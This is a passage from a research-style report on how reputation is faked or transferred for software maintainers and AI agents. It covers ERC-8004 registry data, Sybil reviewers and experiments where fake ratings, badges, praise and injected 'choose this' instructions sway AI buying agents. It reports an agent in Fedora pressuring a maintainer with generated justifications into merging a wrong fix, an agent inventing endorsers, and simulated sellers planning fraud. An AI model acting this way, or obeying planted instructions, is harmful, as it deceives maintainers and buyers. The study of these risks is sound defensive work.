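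Jia Tan needed about two years to become a trusted maintainer. Kai Gritun had code in well-known projects within two weeks, but did not gain the right to publish anything itself. The number of merged contributions is therefore becoming weaker evidence of long commitment, but the time they span is still hard to fake.

People also take credit for contributions they did not write. The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, told GitHub in an interview that they had seen contributors duplicate other people's pull requests. If a maintainer merges the copy, the copier's profile shows a merged pull request for work somebody else did.

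Fedora is a version of Linux that volunteers and company staff develop together. In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on its quality testing, used the project's mailing lists to ask a contributor to rein in what appeared to be an AI agent using the contributor's account. The agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to that account and closed others with explanations that were wrong or merely repeated the original report. It had also proposed an incorrect fix for Anaconda, Fedora's installation program. When a maintainer objected, it kept replying with generated justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged the fix. The Anaconda team later reversed the fix, but two related changes had already been released in version 45.5, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

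*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) traces the account's bug reports back to at least 2016, long before such agents existed. Williamson found nothing suspicious until 7 April 2026. The contributor replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that he was back in control. But the GitHub account he named as his own was an hour old, and his messages did not read like his earlier ones. Williamson saw three possibilities and did not claim to know which was right. The contributor might be telling the truth, he might have been running the agent all along, or an attacker might still be writing in his name. It's FOSS treats the theft as established, but Williamson's evidence does not establish it.

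The old account's decade of history probably had little to do with the Anaconda team accepting bad code. The account let the agent reassign and close bug reports until Fedora withdrew those rights, but the Anaconda fix came from a separate account on GitHub. Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, wrote that its operator had initially looked like "a new eager contributor". The team accepted the code because the operator's replies were plausible.

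Nobody has established what the agent was for. Williamson found nothing outright malicious. Kolman pointed out that an automated attack like the one on XZ Utils could look very similar in its early stages, with harmless changes and slowly growing trust. Such an attack would indeed be hard to recognise, but a badly supervised agent would have left much the same traces. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that an agent in a British government cybersecurity test did invent people to endorse its malicious pull request, which the maintainer rejected.

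### How long the attacks lasted and what gave them away

The table compares the cases with reasonably firm dates.

| Case | Change of control | First harmful or suspicious act | Exposed | What outsiders could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential Plugin | By May 2025 | 8 August 2025 | 7 April 2026 | New publishing account, author name and domain registrant |
| QuickLens | 1 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 | By 2 March 2026 | New owner on the store page, new permissions |
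| Fedora account | Uncertain | 7 April 2026 | 27 May 2026 | Odd comments, links to newly created accounts |
| postmark-mcp | None known | 17 September 2025 | By 26 September 2025 | One added line of code |
| XZ Utils | Gradual, through promotion | February 2024 | Late March 2024 | Slower logins |

In both sales, a public sign of the new owner appeared before the harm, by 88 days for Essential Plugin and 16 days for QuickLens. A user who stopped accepting updates whenever the owner changed, and resumed only after someone had inspected the new code, could have avoided both attacks. The inspection would have had to cover what the software did while running, because the worst of the QuickLens code was not in its files. This rule would not have helped against postmark-mcp, whose developer never changed.

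The signals users normally rely on stayed favourable throughout. The plugins had 400,000 genuine installations, and QuickLens had earned its badge. Investigators made progress by examining current conduct, such as a program's speed, the code in an update or the wording of a reply. This is a reason to prefer repeated tests of an AI agent's present work to longer records of its past work.

Stronger logins would have helped with only some of these routes. InfoQ notes that npm, the registry that hosted postmark-mcp, now requires maintainers of its most important packages to confirm each login with a second device or code. It's FOSS reports that Fedora has debated such a requirement since the XZ Utils attack but has not adopted it. Such a requirement makes accounts harder to steal, but it would not have slowed Jia Tan, and it does little against a sale because a willing seller will hand over the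 second device or register the buyer's.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than those in undiscovered attacks, because the table can't include backdoors that are still dormant and undetected. Malicious code in a plugin bought in the summer of 2026 could still be dormant in December if the buyer followed the Essential Plugin timetable. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor only because he investigated a half-second slowdown, which a better-written backdoor might not have caused.

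Case reports also leave out honest sales, because nobody has a reason to report them. Suppose 1,000 plugins change hands in a year and 20 of the buyers are malicious. If investigators expose five of them, every sale in the news will be malicious, although only 2% of all sales were, and the other 15 attacks will remain unknown. The five are also likely to be those that caused the most visible damage.

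To estimate a rate, researchers would need to list all transfers before knowing how they turned out, then follow each one. Plugin and extension stores could compile such a list from their own records. Anyone could use the public ledger to start a list for agents registered under ERC-8004, but it would miss every change of control that involves no token transfer.

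## Measurements of reputation in live agent registries and marketplaces

Case reports depend on somebody noticing an attack, but researchers can read every registration, rating and token transfer on the blockchains that host ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues examined these records up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Their data include 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. The study measures how much of the displayed reputation may be fabricated, but not how much of it the current owners bought.

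### Few registered agents offer a service

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

The second row amounts to roughly 12,000 agents across the three chains. An agent is counted if its file declares a service, so the number that do useful work is probably lower.

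53% of agents on Ethereum and 37% on Base have never had a registration file. Most owners who add one later do so within a day, so an old registration without a file rarely becomes a working agent. On BSC, 79% of agents have a valid file, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC, share essentially the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

A separate count by OB-David supports the Ethereum figures. By 9 June, 1,652 agents on Ethereum had at least one recorded client, close to the 1,559 rated agents that Xiong and colleagues had found four weeks earlier. About 95% of all agents there had none, and only 35 had more than four. An agent with 140 clients, like the translator in the earlier example, would be very rare. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

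Agents may be busier than these counts show. Participants in the discussion of OB-David's results pointed out that most dealings happen off the ledger and that Ethereum's fees discourage people from recording them. But unrecorded dealings don't help a stranger who has only the registry to judge an agent by.

Owners had registered 20,291 of the idle Ethereum agents in batches, by OB-David's count, which gives dealers a potential supply of aged identities.

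### Ratings without a common scale or proof of a job

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating and lets reviewers choose the tag that explains it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 2,946 records tagged "trade" that were all 0 and 957 tagged "miner-vouch" that were all 1, so both tags seem to be for yes-or-no ratings. Another 732 records tagged "revenues" averaged about 1,640. Scales can also vary within a tag, since some of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" appear to be out of 5 and others out of 100.

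Good work can lower a plain average of such numbers. If 15 delighted clients each gave the translation agent 5 out of 5, its average would fall from 96 to 87, nearly as far as if they had each given it 0.

A feedback record can link to a file that cites a payment or identifies a task. Xiong and colleagues found neither kind of evidence for 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC. When they counted only the Ethereum records whose linked file they could open, they found neither for 95.4%.

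Honest clients may not bother to attach a receipt, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone a payment of the type x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test can overcount clients because it includes payments to any recipient, but it also misses clients who used a free service, paid another way or paid from a different wallet.

Many ratings also aren't presented as customer reviews. Common tags include "reachable" on Ethereum and "contractrisk" on Base, and a monitoring service can, without buying anything, check whether an agent answers. De Rossi and colleagues provided for such "watch tower" reviewers in a draft of the standard. The lack of receipts therefore doesn't mean that nearly all ratings are fake, though it usually prevents a buyer from confirming that a rating came from a customer.

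### What a better score costs

Since one oversized rating can move a plain average anywhere, a careful buyer's software would cap each rating at some maximum, *v*<sub>max</sub>. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, and an attacker wants to raise the mean to τ. After *k* more ratings at the maximum, the mean is (*nm* + *kv*<sub>max</sub>)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to τ and solving for *k* gives

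*k* = *n*(τ − *m*)/(*v*<sub>max</sub> − τ),

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 on a scale up to 100 needs 10 × 10/10 = 10 perfect ratings to reach 90.

Xiong and colleagues put the median fee for one rating at $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. On Taobao in 2014, the lowest average commission for a single fake purchase was $0.28, about a hundred times the fee on Base.

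Most agents have so few ratings that an attacker needs even less. For the median rated agent on each chain, one top rating is enough to reach 90, so the median cost of manipulation is the fee for one rating.

The number of ratings needed rises steeply as the target approaches the maximum. Suppose a rival of the translation agent has 140 ratings averaging 80 and wants to match the translation agent's average of 96. The rival needs 140 × 16/4 = 560 ratings of 100, which cost about $31 on Ethereum and $1.51 on Base. It also pays a small fee to fund each new wallet, but it may not need many wallets, since one reviewer on Base left 1,181 records for a single agent.

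Destroying a good score takes less effort than building one. Ten ratings of zero would lower the translation agent's average from 96 to 89.6, below a buyer's threshold of 90, for less than 3 cents on Base. If rating values have no limit, a single rating is enough. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

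Xiong and colleagues report that the median paid agent on Base received 70 cents, 259 times the cost of manipulation. This comparison makes the attack look more profitable than it is, because the 70 cents is everything the agent took in over the period, while an attacker gains only the extra business that a better score brings. The median also excludes all the agents with no traceable payments. But it excludes payments through escrow accounts and shared wallets too, so some agents earned more than their traceable payments. For now, reputation on these registries is extremely cheap to fake but gives access to very little money.

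### Reviewers with a common funder

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers with the same principal by tracing the source of each reviewer's first funds. A new wallet has no money for fees, so someone normally has to send it some of the chain's own currency, and that transfer stays on the ledger. The researchers grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same address. If one reviewer funded another, both went into the group of whoever funded the first. The researchers merged groups on different chains if they had the same funder, and treated the reviewers in these groups as Sybil identities.

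| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score without the flagged feedback, for agents with other feedback | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

A second set of results in the same paper differs somewhat. The share of agents with no other feedback is 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, and the median change on Base is +9.0 instead of +0.2. In both sets, most rated agents on BSC and Base would have no rating left.

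Flagged reviewers clearly raise the scores of the agents they rate only on Ethereum. Of the rated Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had flagged feedback. Removing it lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents that still had other ratings. On BSC, removing flagged feedback raised the typical score. One group of 20 reviewers there wrote 21,863 records, almost three quarters of the chain's feedback, and gave a score of 70 in most of them. At its busiest, the group produced a rating every 14 seconds, so the process was surely automated. A score of 70 is an odd choice for making agents look excellent, so the aim may have been a large number of ratings rather than a high average, though nobody has established this.

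A common funder is also imperfect evidence of a common principal. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same few addresses. Two strangers who withdrew money from one of these addresses and later rated different agents would be grouped together. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges often pay from ordinary addresses, and neither the paper nor its appendices discusses exchanges. The flagged shares could therefore include an unknown number of genuine, unconnected reviewers.

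This problem is probably worst on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote about three ratings each, compared with about 11 for the others. Both disposable wallets and ordinary customers who rated an agent or two would produce that pattern. On BSC, flagged reviewers averaged about 630 ratings, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary customers.

The few ratings with receipts raise the same doubt. On Base, 770 ratings cite a payment, and the test flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a self-declared receipt means little, because a reviewer can invent one. But they also confirmed that 669 of the cited payments took place. All but one went into the escrow account of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system from the agent platform Virtuals that holds a buyer's money until the agent delivers. So at least 612 of the flagged ratings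 cite a real payment. Some principals may have paid their own agents through the escrow and lost the platform's fee each time, or the test may have flagged real customers.

The test also misses some suspicious reviewers. It ignores smart contracts as funders, so it leaves out perhaps the most blatant group on Base. One operator funded 80 wallets through a contract, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. Of the 80 wallets, 79 never made another transaction. An attacker who knows about the test could also fund each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange. Those wallets would pass if the test exempted exchanges to protect honest customers.

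Counting people would be more reliable than counting funders, but ERC-8004 doesn't require anyone to give a name. Moltbook has 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 people, so one vote per agent would give the average person 88 votes. Download counts for agent tools have a similar weakness, since one machine can download the same tool many times.

### A later count of Base

*Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (TrustAgent, 2026) gives a more recent count of the feedback on Base. TrustAgent sells trust scores for agents, so it benefits if people distrust the raw ratings, but it has published its data and the program that collected them. By 28 July it had found 374,082 records. Three quarters of them concerned a single agent and came from 62 addresses, or about 4,530 records per address. The same addresses added 3,309 more in a day. Elsewhere on Base, one address had rated 14,579 agents,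 while 90% of all reviewers had rated only one agent.

The 62 addresses are very unlikely to be ordinary customers. The other patterns are less clear. An address that rates thousands of agents could belong to a company that openly publishes automated risk scores, and many honest customers would rate only one agent.

These figures also conflict with the earlier study. Xiong and colleagues counted 122,798 records on Base in May and reported that no agent had more than 1,552. In July, Base had about 93,000 records, excluding those of the dominant agent. Since nobody can delete a record, at least one of the counts must be wrong or cover something different.

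TrustAgent then applied its own Sybil filter to the 150 agents' 498 records and flagged 8.8% of them, compared with 92.6% of Base feedback in the earlier study. It attributes the gap to weighting, because its sample gives every agent an equal chance of selection, whereas a few heavily rated agents can dominate a count of all records.

Weighting cannot be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues found flagged feedback on 96% of Base's rated agents. At that rate, a typical sample of 150 agents would include about 144 with at least one flagged record, which is already 29% of 498. The two filters evidently flag different sets of reviewers, even though both start from the reviewer's first funder. A buyer could therefore get very different scores for the same agent from different scoring services.

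### Scoring left to others

The standard's designers did not intend the registry's plain average as a finished trust score. In their first draft, De Rossi and colleagues left complex scoring to outside services so that these could develop more sophisticated methods. In a later draft, they describe the standard's contribution as making signals public in a common format. RNWY reports that in a February 2026 podcast Davide Crapis, one of the designers, suggested independent monitoring services called "watchtowers". Gatta and colleagues also treat an agent's reputation as whatever a particular marketplace calculates from the public feedback, so the same agent may have several reputations.

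Leaving scoring to outside services is reasonable, because a buyer of medical advice needs a stricter score than a buyer of pizza, and attackers would quickly learn to exploit a single official formula. But those services have to work with the records that exist. If the flags on Base are mostly right, a perfect filter would leave 87% of rated agents with no score. That would be less misleading than a fabricated 96, but it would not help a buyer choose.

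The division also fails if buyers skip the filtering, and Xiong and colleagues report that most applications using the summary function do. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an autonomous buyer that bases payments directly on an unfiltered score can risk any amount of money, because the registry does not limit the loss.

Xiong and colleagues want the standard to provide more protection. They recommend a single test for whether an agent is live and a fixed scale for each tag. The default summary should use a median or trimmed mean and limit each reviewer's influence. Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or the registry should at least count ratings with and without evidence separately. Influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it, for example by requiring a deposit that dishonest reviewers forfeit. They also want a default Sybil filter that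 limits the combined weight of reviewers with the same funder. Reputations should carry over from one chain to another only after these changes, because attackers could otherwise manipulate the weakest chain and use the resulting reputation everywhere.

These measures work better together than alone. A median stops one absurd rating from deciding the score, but it does little against an attacker with many wallets. If an agent has 10 ratings and none is above 90, 11 perfect ratings raise its median to 100, for about 3 cents on Base. A limit on each reviewer forces the attacker to use 11 wallets, and a limit on each funder forces the attacker to find 11 apparently independent sources of money. A payment requirement adds less protection than it seems to if the principal can pay itself. None of the recommendations would stop the sale of an honestly earned record.

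### No documented sale of a rated agent

Agents registered under ERC-8004 do change owners, but none of these studies documents the sale of one with an established reputation. Xiong and colleagues collected token transfers after registration but report no sales. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also includes transfers, which could be used to look for sales.

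Many transfers have an innocent explanation. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 newly registered agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, presumably those of its users. A buyer that treated every transfer as a sale would suspect almost all of Nookplot's agents. RNWY's agent lookup site marks a change of ownership with a neutral grey badge and reserves amber for suspicious patterns such as coordinated reviews. This avoids casting suspicion on innocent transfers, but software that reacts only to warnings would ignore a real sale.

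The means to trade agents already exist. RNWY describes Virtuals as a marketplace for owning and trading shares in agents, although buying a share need not change who operates the agent. In the discussion thread for De Rossi and colleagues' standard, a developer writes that the NFT marketplace OpenSea now supports ERC-8217, the proposal that ties an agent to a collectible. According to RNWY, a guide by the company Eco promotes a "marketplace for proven agents", in which agents are resold with their reputations.

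*What Does It Mean to Sell an AI Agent?* (Antoine, 2026), a post on a blockchain software company's blog, compares three standards that differ in what the buyer of an agent gets. Under ERC-7857, an outside service re-encrypts the agent's private data for the buyer, who takes over the agent as it is. Under ERC-8170, the seller keeps the original and the buyer receives a copy that starts with no reputation. Under ERC-8181, the agent's token belongs to an account that the token itself controls, so nobody can sell it in the usual way.

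ERC-8170 comes closest to separating an agent's skill from its record, since a copy of an agent can inherit what the original knew but must earn its own ratings. ERC-8181's protection is weaker than it appears. Antoine notes that someone with the right permission can still appoint new operators while the agent's address and history stay the same, so a seller could accept money for that appointment without transferring the token.

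Antoine illustrates the choice with an invented example of an agent that has completed 2,400 jobs and receives a $50,000 offer. RNWY's account of a fraudster who buys an agent with a good record is also hypothetical.

The lack of documented sales is weak evidence that none have happened, because a seller can hand over a private key without leaving a trace. Sales are probably rare so far, though, because a cheat has little reason to pay for an honest record while ten perfect ratings cost 3 cents, and few agents have enough customers to be worth taking over. Sales may become more common if registries make fabricating ratings expensive.

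Researchers could look for sales of agents now by matching token transfers with payments in the same transaction. They could limit the search to agents that had credible feedback before the transfer, which would exclude most of the placeholders and new agents that platforms hand to their users. They could then compare each agent's ratings before and after the sale. The number of sales found would be a minimum, since some sales leave no such record.

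## Experiments on whether reputation signals change what buyers and AI agents choose

A reputation is worth buying only if it changes what customers do. We cannot tell from the live registries whether it does, because so few registered agents have customers. On human platforms, the best-rated sellers are often also the most skilled, but experimenters can separate the two effects by changing a seller's reputation and keeping everything else the same.

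### One seller under eight names

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment with John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer and co-author of the study. Swanson's eBay score, the number of users who had praised him minus the number who had complained, was above 2,000. He opened seven new identities with no ratings and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established identity and the other under a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks with the same starting price and information, and buyers got the same service under every identity.

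In the 198 pairs that counted, the established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new identities sold 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established identity 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 sale. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% less to 19% more, so the evidence for a premium is borderline.

Someone who buys an aged account is in much the same position as Swanson, because the purchase gives them only an established identity and doesn't change their goods, skill or honesty. The experiment measures the monetary value of that whole identity, including its age, because eBay marked new users with a sunglasses icon for their first 30 days.

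Some bidders may also have recognised Swanson. Counting each bidder once per lot, users who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of bidders on his established identity's lots and 11% on the new identities' lots. This makes it harder to tell how much of the premium came from the public score. That uncertainty matters less when estimating what an account is worth, because someone who buys the account and takes it over unnoticed also gets its regular customers.

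An honest trader who paid $200 for such an account would need about 165 sales to recover the money from the higher prices alone. The number of sales matters more to a cheat than the higher prices, because a cheat keeps the whole payment. But the new identities sold almost as often as the old one, so a cheat selling cheap postcards could have done nearly as well with a free account, at least until buyers complained. Reputation may matter more for expensive goods, as Ba and Pavlou found in an experiment.

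In a follow-up with 35 pairs of lots, the researchers gave some of the new identities one or two complaints and found no measurable effect on sales or prices. With so few lots, they could have missed a small effect. Their main conjecture is that most buyers looked at the overall score in the listing and never clicked through to the comments.

### Ratings and badges in a simulated shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products on a page and asked AI agents to pick a good one for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They analyzed between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each of three models. Because the changes were random, products without a given advantage served as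 the control group for those with it.

The researchers estimated how much each change multiplies the odds that a model picks a product. For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 stars multiplies the odds by about 2.3. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, which become 2.3 to 9, or a 20.3% chance. The table starts from a 10% chance in every case. The row for reviews is derived from the published estimates.

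| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

In Sherry He and colleagues' study of fake reviews, the median Amazon product had 45 reviews and a 4.5-star rating when the researchers first saw its seller recruiting reviewers. Raising that rating to 4.6 would take 45 × 0.1/(5 − 4.6) = 11.25 fake five-star reviews, so twelve would be enough. If GPT-4.1 behaved as it did in the simulated shop, those twelve reviews could double the product's chance of being selected.

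The badge affected Claude's and Gemini's choices more than an extra 0.1 stars did, and affected GPT-4.1's about as much. A badge that stays in place after a sale, like the one Google gave the QuickLens browser extension, could therefore be a large part of what a buyer pays for.

Small differences in ratings also had a large effect on the models' choices. With an extra 0.1 stars, a product could cost about a quarter more and keep its share of Gemini's choices, a third more with Claude, and two thirds more with GPT-4.1. Swanson's human customers paid about 8% more for a score above 2,000 than for no score. The goods and scales are too different for a precise comparison, and the agents were not spending anyone's money, but these results don't suggest that ratings influence AI agents less than people.

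The badge lost much of its effect when Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore a product's position on the page and prioritise price. Telling them only to ignore position made little difference, although position had strong effects of its own. The badge still worked when the agents received a plain text list, which is closer than a web page to how software would read an agent registry.

These choices do not make the agents irrational, because they could not open a product page or read a review to check a rating, and a higher rating normally indicates a better product. The experiment shows that a false rating works as well as a true one on an agent that sees only the number. It does not show how the same agent would respond to evidence of fraud.

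In another test, the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, so a rational agent should always have picked that one. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 29% of trials, GPT-4.1 in about 15% and the older GPT-4o in 72%. Failures were rarer when the rating gap was wider. A small rating advantage therefore doesn't guarantee every sale for attackers or honest sellers.

### What sellers write about themselves

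A shop calculates its star ratings, but sellers write their own descriptions and can claim to be popular at no cost. An ERC-8004 agent's registration file contains a self-written description of this kind.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested false reputation claims in a simulated market that Microsoft built. AI agents shopped for customers, and other AI agents represented restaurants and contractors. In some runs, one business added false credentials to its description, such as a listing in the Michelin Guide. In others, it added invented reviews and a claim of more than 50,000 satisfied customers. In a third set, it added text posing as an instruction to choose it. In the control runs, its description was honest. The researchers ran each condition five times and counted the payments that business received, out of a possible three per run.

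Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted false credentials and invented reviews, but GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did not. The fake instructions often redirected all of these last three models' payments to the manipulator. False credentials and popularity claims also clearly raised the manipulator's income from the two open models.

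Five runs with three payments each are enough to reveal a collapse but could easily miss a moderate effect. The experiment also had no condition in which a restaurant's award was real, so it cannot show whether a model that ignored the false Michelin listing detected an unsupported claim or simply ignores all awards, including real ones.

How quickly a business responded affected the models' choices more than anything it wrote. In a separate test by Bansal and colleagues, the models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. A dishonest seller that answers quickly may not need a reputation if the buyer never compares offers.

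Two other studies looked at how agents choose between outside tools, such as those that fetch a forecast or send an email. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool and added a sentence to one copy's description. They tested each sentence on 258 requests with the tools in both orders, making 516 cases. Both orders were needed because GPT-4.1, given two identical tools, used the first correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

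When one of two copies of a tool claimed that over 100,000 users trusted it, GPT-4.1 used that copy correctly in 57.9% of cases and the unedited one in 45.0% (a model could use both). Claims of 10,000 and of 10 million users had almost the same effect. The edited copy got between 11% and 18% more use when it claimed GitHub stars, and claiming a hundred times as many stars made no clear difference. Neither kind of claim had much effect on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. A sentence that called the tool the most effective one and told the models to use it whenever possible had a far larger effect on both models, giving the edited copy more than seven times the use of the unedited one.

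A wider comparison covered ten models and 1,316 cases. OpenAI's o4-mini reacted most strongly to a company's name in a tool's description. It used a tool described as "Trusted by OpenAI" in 76.0% of cases and an otherwise identical tool without that phrase in 8.8%.

These results suggest that GPT-4.1's choices depended on the kind of sentence rather than the number in it. A developer can therefore influence such a model by claiming GitHub stars for free instead of buying them at 10 cents each, as long as the agent never looks them up.

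In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models, mainly the small GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The study of praise covered 12,760 trials with nano and 3,480 with mini. Each trial offered two tools with the same core description, and in the control condition neither tool had any praise. A vague claim that a tool was popular among developers raised its share of choices by 18 percentage points with nano and 16 with mini. Combining four kinds of praise, including superlatives and unnamed expert endorsements, raised the share by about 43 points, from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it by 28 points with nano and 40 with mini.

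Wang held out three task types for a final check. The combined praise still added more than 30 points on these tasks, but the effect of popularity claims alone was no longer statistically clear. The results are provisional because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims.

In an earlier, exploratory part of the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely responded to popularity claims alone but still picked a description full of sales language 68% of the time. In another exploratory test, with 820 trials on four models, adding invented statistics and endorsements to a description that already contained praise made no measurable difference. However, three of the models were already choosing the praised tool nearly every time. None of the models in these studies is among the strongest available in December 2026, and stronger models may be harder to fool,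 as most of the more capable models were in the Microsoft market.

### Evidence the agent had in front of it

An experiment can show that an agent is gullible only if it gives the agent a reason for doubt. Wang did this by praising a tool whose description showed it could not do the job. Neither GPT-5.4 model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise.

The results were different for numerical limits. When a tool's limit was too small for the task, praising that tool raised the share of wrong choices from 16% to 51% with nano and from 0% to 21% with mini. In one task, the user had a 300-megabyte file, and the praised tool accepted files of up to 5 megabytes while its rival accepted up to 2 gigabytes. Nano chose the 5-megabyte tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang separated numerical limits from the others only after seeing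 the data, so the pattern needs to be tested again. Still, the models failed to use available evidence, since both tools' descriptions stated the limits.

Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% and mini's from 89% to 100%. An agent registry could similarly show the date of the last ownership transfer next to the average rating, so that buyers don't have to search the ledger for it, but nobody has tested whether agents would act on the date.

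These tests of AI agents also did not vary an account's age, reveal a change of owner or let the agent inspect the ratings behind an average. An experiment could offer a buying agent two translators, each with an average rating of 96 from 140 clients. In one version, all the clients would be independent. In a second, a single wallet would have funded every client of one translator, and in a third, one translator's account would have recently changed owners. The agent would have a tool for looking up funding and transfers. Researchers could record how often it used the tool and how often it changed its choice after finding something suspicious, to distinguish agents that don't check from agents that check but disregard what they find.

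### Repeated dealing, real money and attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments end after one choice. In a real market, a cheated client can leave a bad rating and avoid the seller next time. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not learn from past transactions.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o agents trade with each other over several rounds. Only the sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers saw each seller's past ratings. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller $4. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4.

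The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. In five runs, every seller planned to take advantage of the end of the market, when ratings would no longer matter, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. On average, 46 of 357 sales (13%) were fraudulent. In a second market, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a high-quality product. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if the claim was false. Fraud fell to 14 of 462 sales (3%), and both buyers and sellers earned more.

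Nobody in this market could buy a reputation, but sellers who plan to discard a bad identity might buy a good one. The exact figures deserve caution, because small changes to a simulation can evidently matter as much as the rules it is meant to test. When Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and put them under financial pressure, fraudulent sales in the market without deposits fell to fewer than ten per run, even though the pressure was supposed to encourage cheating.

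Repeated dealing doesn't help much if buyers ignore what they learn. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found that GPT-5.1 agents buying from expert sellers chose mainly by price. Fraud was frequent and largely went unpunished, and private reputations had only small positive effects.

Swanson's customers were the only buyers in these experiments known to have spent their own money. Nobody loses money when a simulated agent chooses badly, but a company that loses money through its buying agent has a reason to change the agent's instructions or add a filter. A careful business may therefore lose less than laboratory results for an unprotected model suggest.

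These experiments may also understate what a persistent attacker can achieve, because the false claims were mostly fixed in advance. Allouah and colleagues tested a limited form of adaptation. They gave an AI seller agent the market shares of all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features, then compared 200 choices made before the change with 200 made after it. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but some added more than 20 points, so an attacker could keep trying until one worked.

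Competitors adapt too, which limits how long such a gain lasts. In Wang's data for nano, the combined praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23. In a market with two equal tools, the first developer to add praise would go from 50% of the choices to 96% (23/24). The other would fall to 4% but could return to 50% by adding the same praise. Each developer gains by adding praise whatever the other does, but once both have done so, their shares are equal again and the praise no longer helps the buyer choose between the tools.

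## Tests of credentials that are meant to be impossible to transfer

If buying agents respond to ratings and badges as strongly as they did in those experiments, cheats will want to buy good records. A registry can try to stop them by binding each record to a secret key, a token that cannot be transferred, a person, a registered company, a chip or the agent's own code. A willing seller will help the buyer get past security checks, so how well a binding works depends on what the seller could still hand over.

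### Keys, and tokens that cannot move

A private key is only a long number, so its owner can sell control of a blockchain address by sending the key in a message. The buyer's main worry is that the seller may keep a copy. Someone who sells the translation agent for $200 this way could use the copy to take the agent back a week later. With an ordinary ERC-8004 agent, the buyer can prevent this by immediately transferring the token to an address of its own.

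A *soulbound token* rules out that precaution because it stays permanently at the address that received it. Issuers use such tokens as identity documents for individuals, and RNWY sells non-transferable identities for AI agents. The buyer of a soulbound agent has to keep using the seller's key, and therefore trust the seller, for as long as the agent earns money. This raises the expected loss on handover in the break-even rule.

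Soulbound tokens deter sales mainly because buyers and sellers distrust each other. They deter much less if the two sides are friends, or if some technology makes trust unnecessary.

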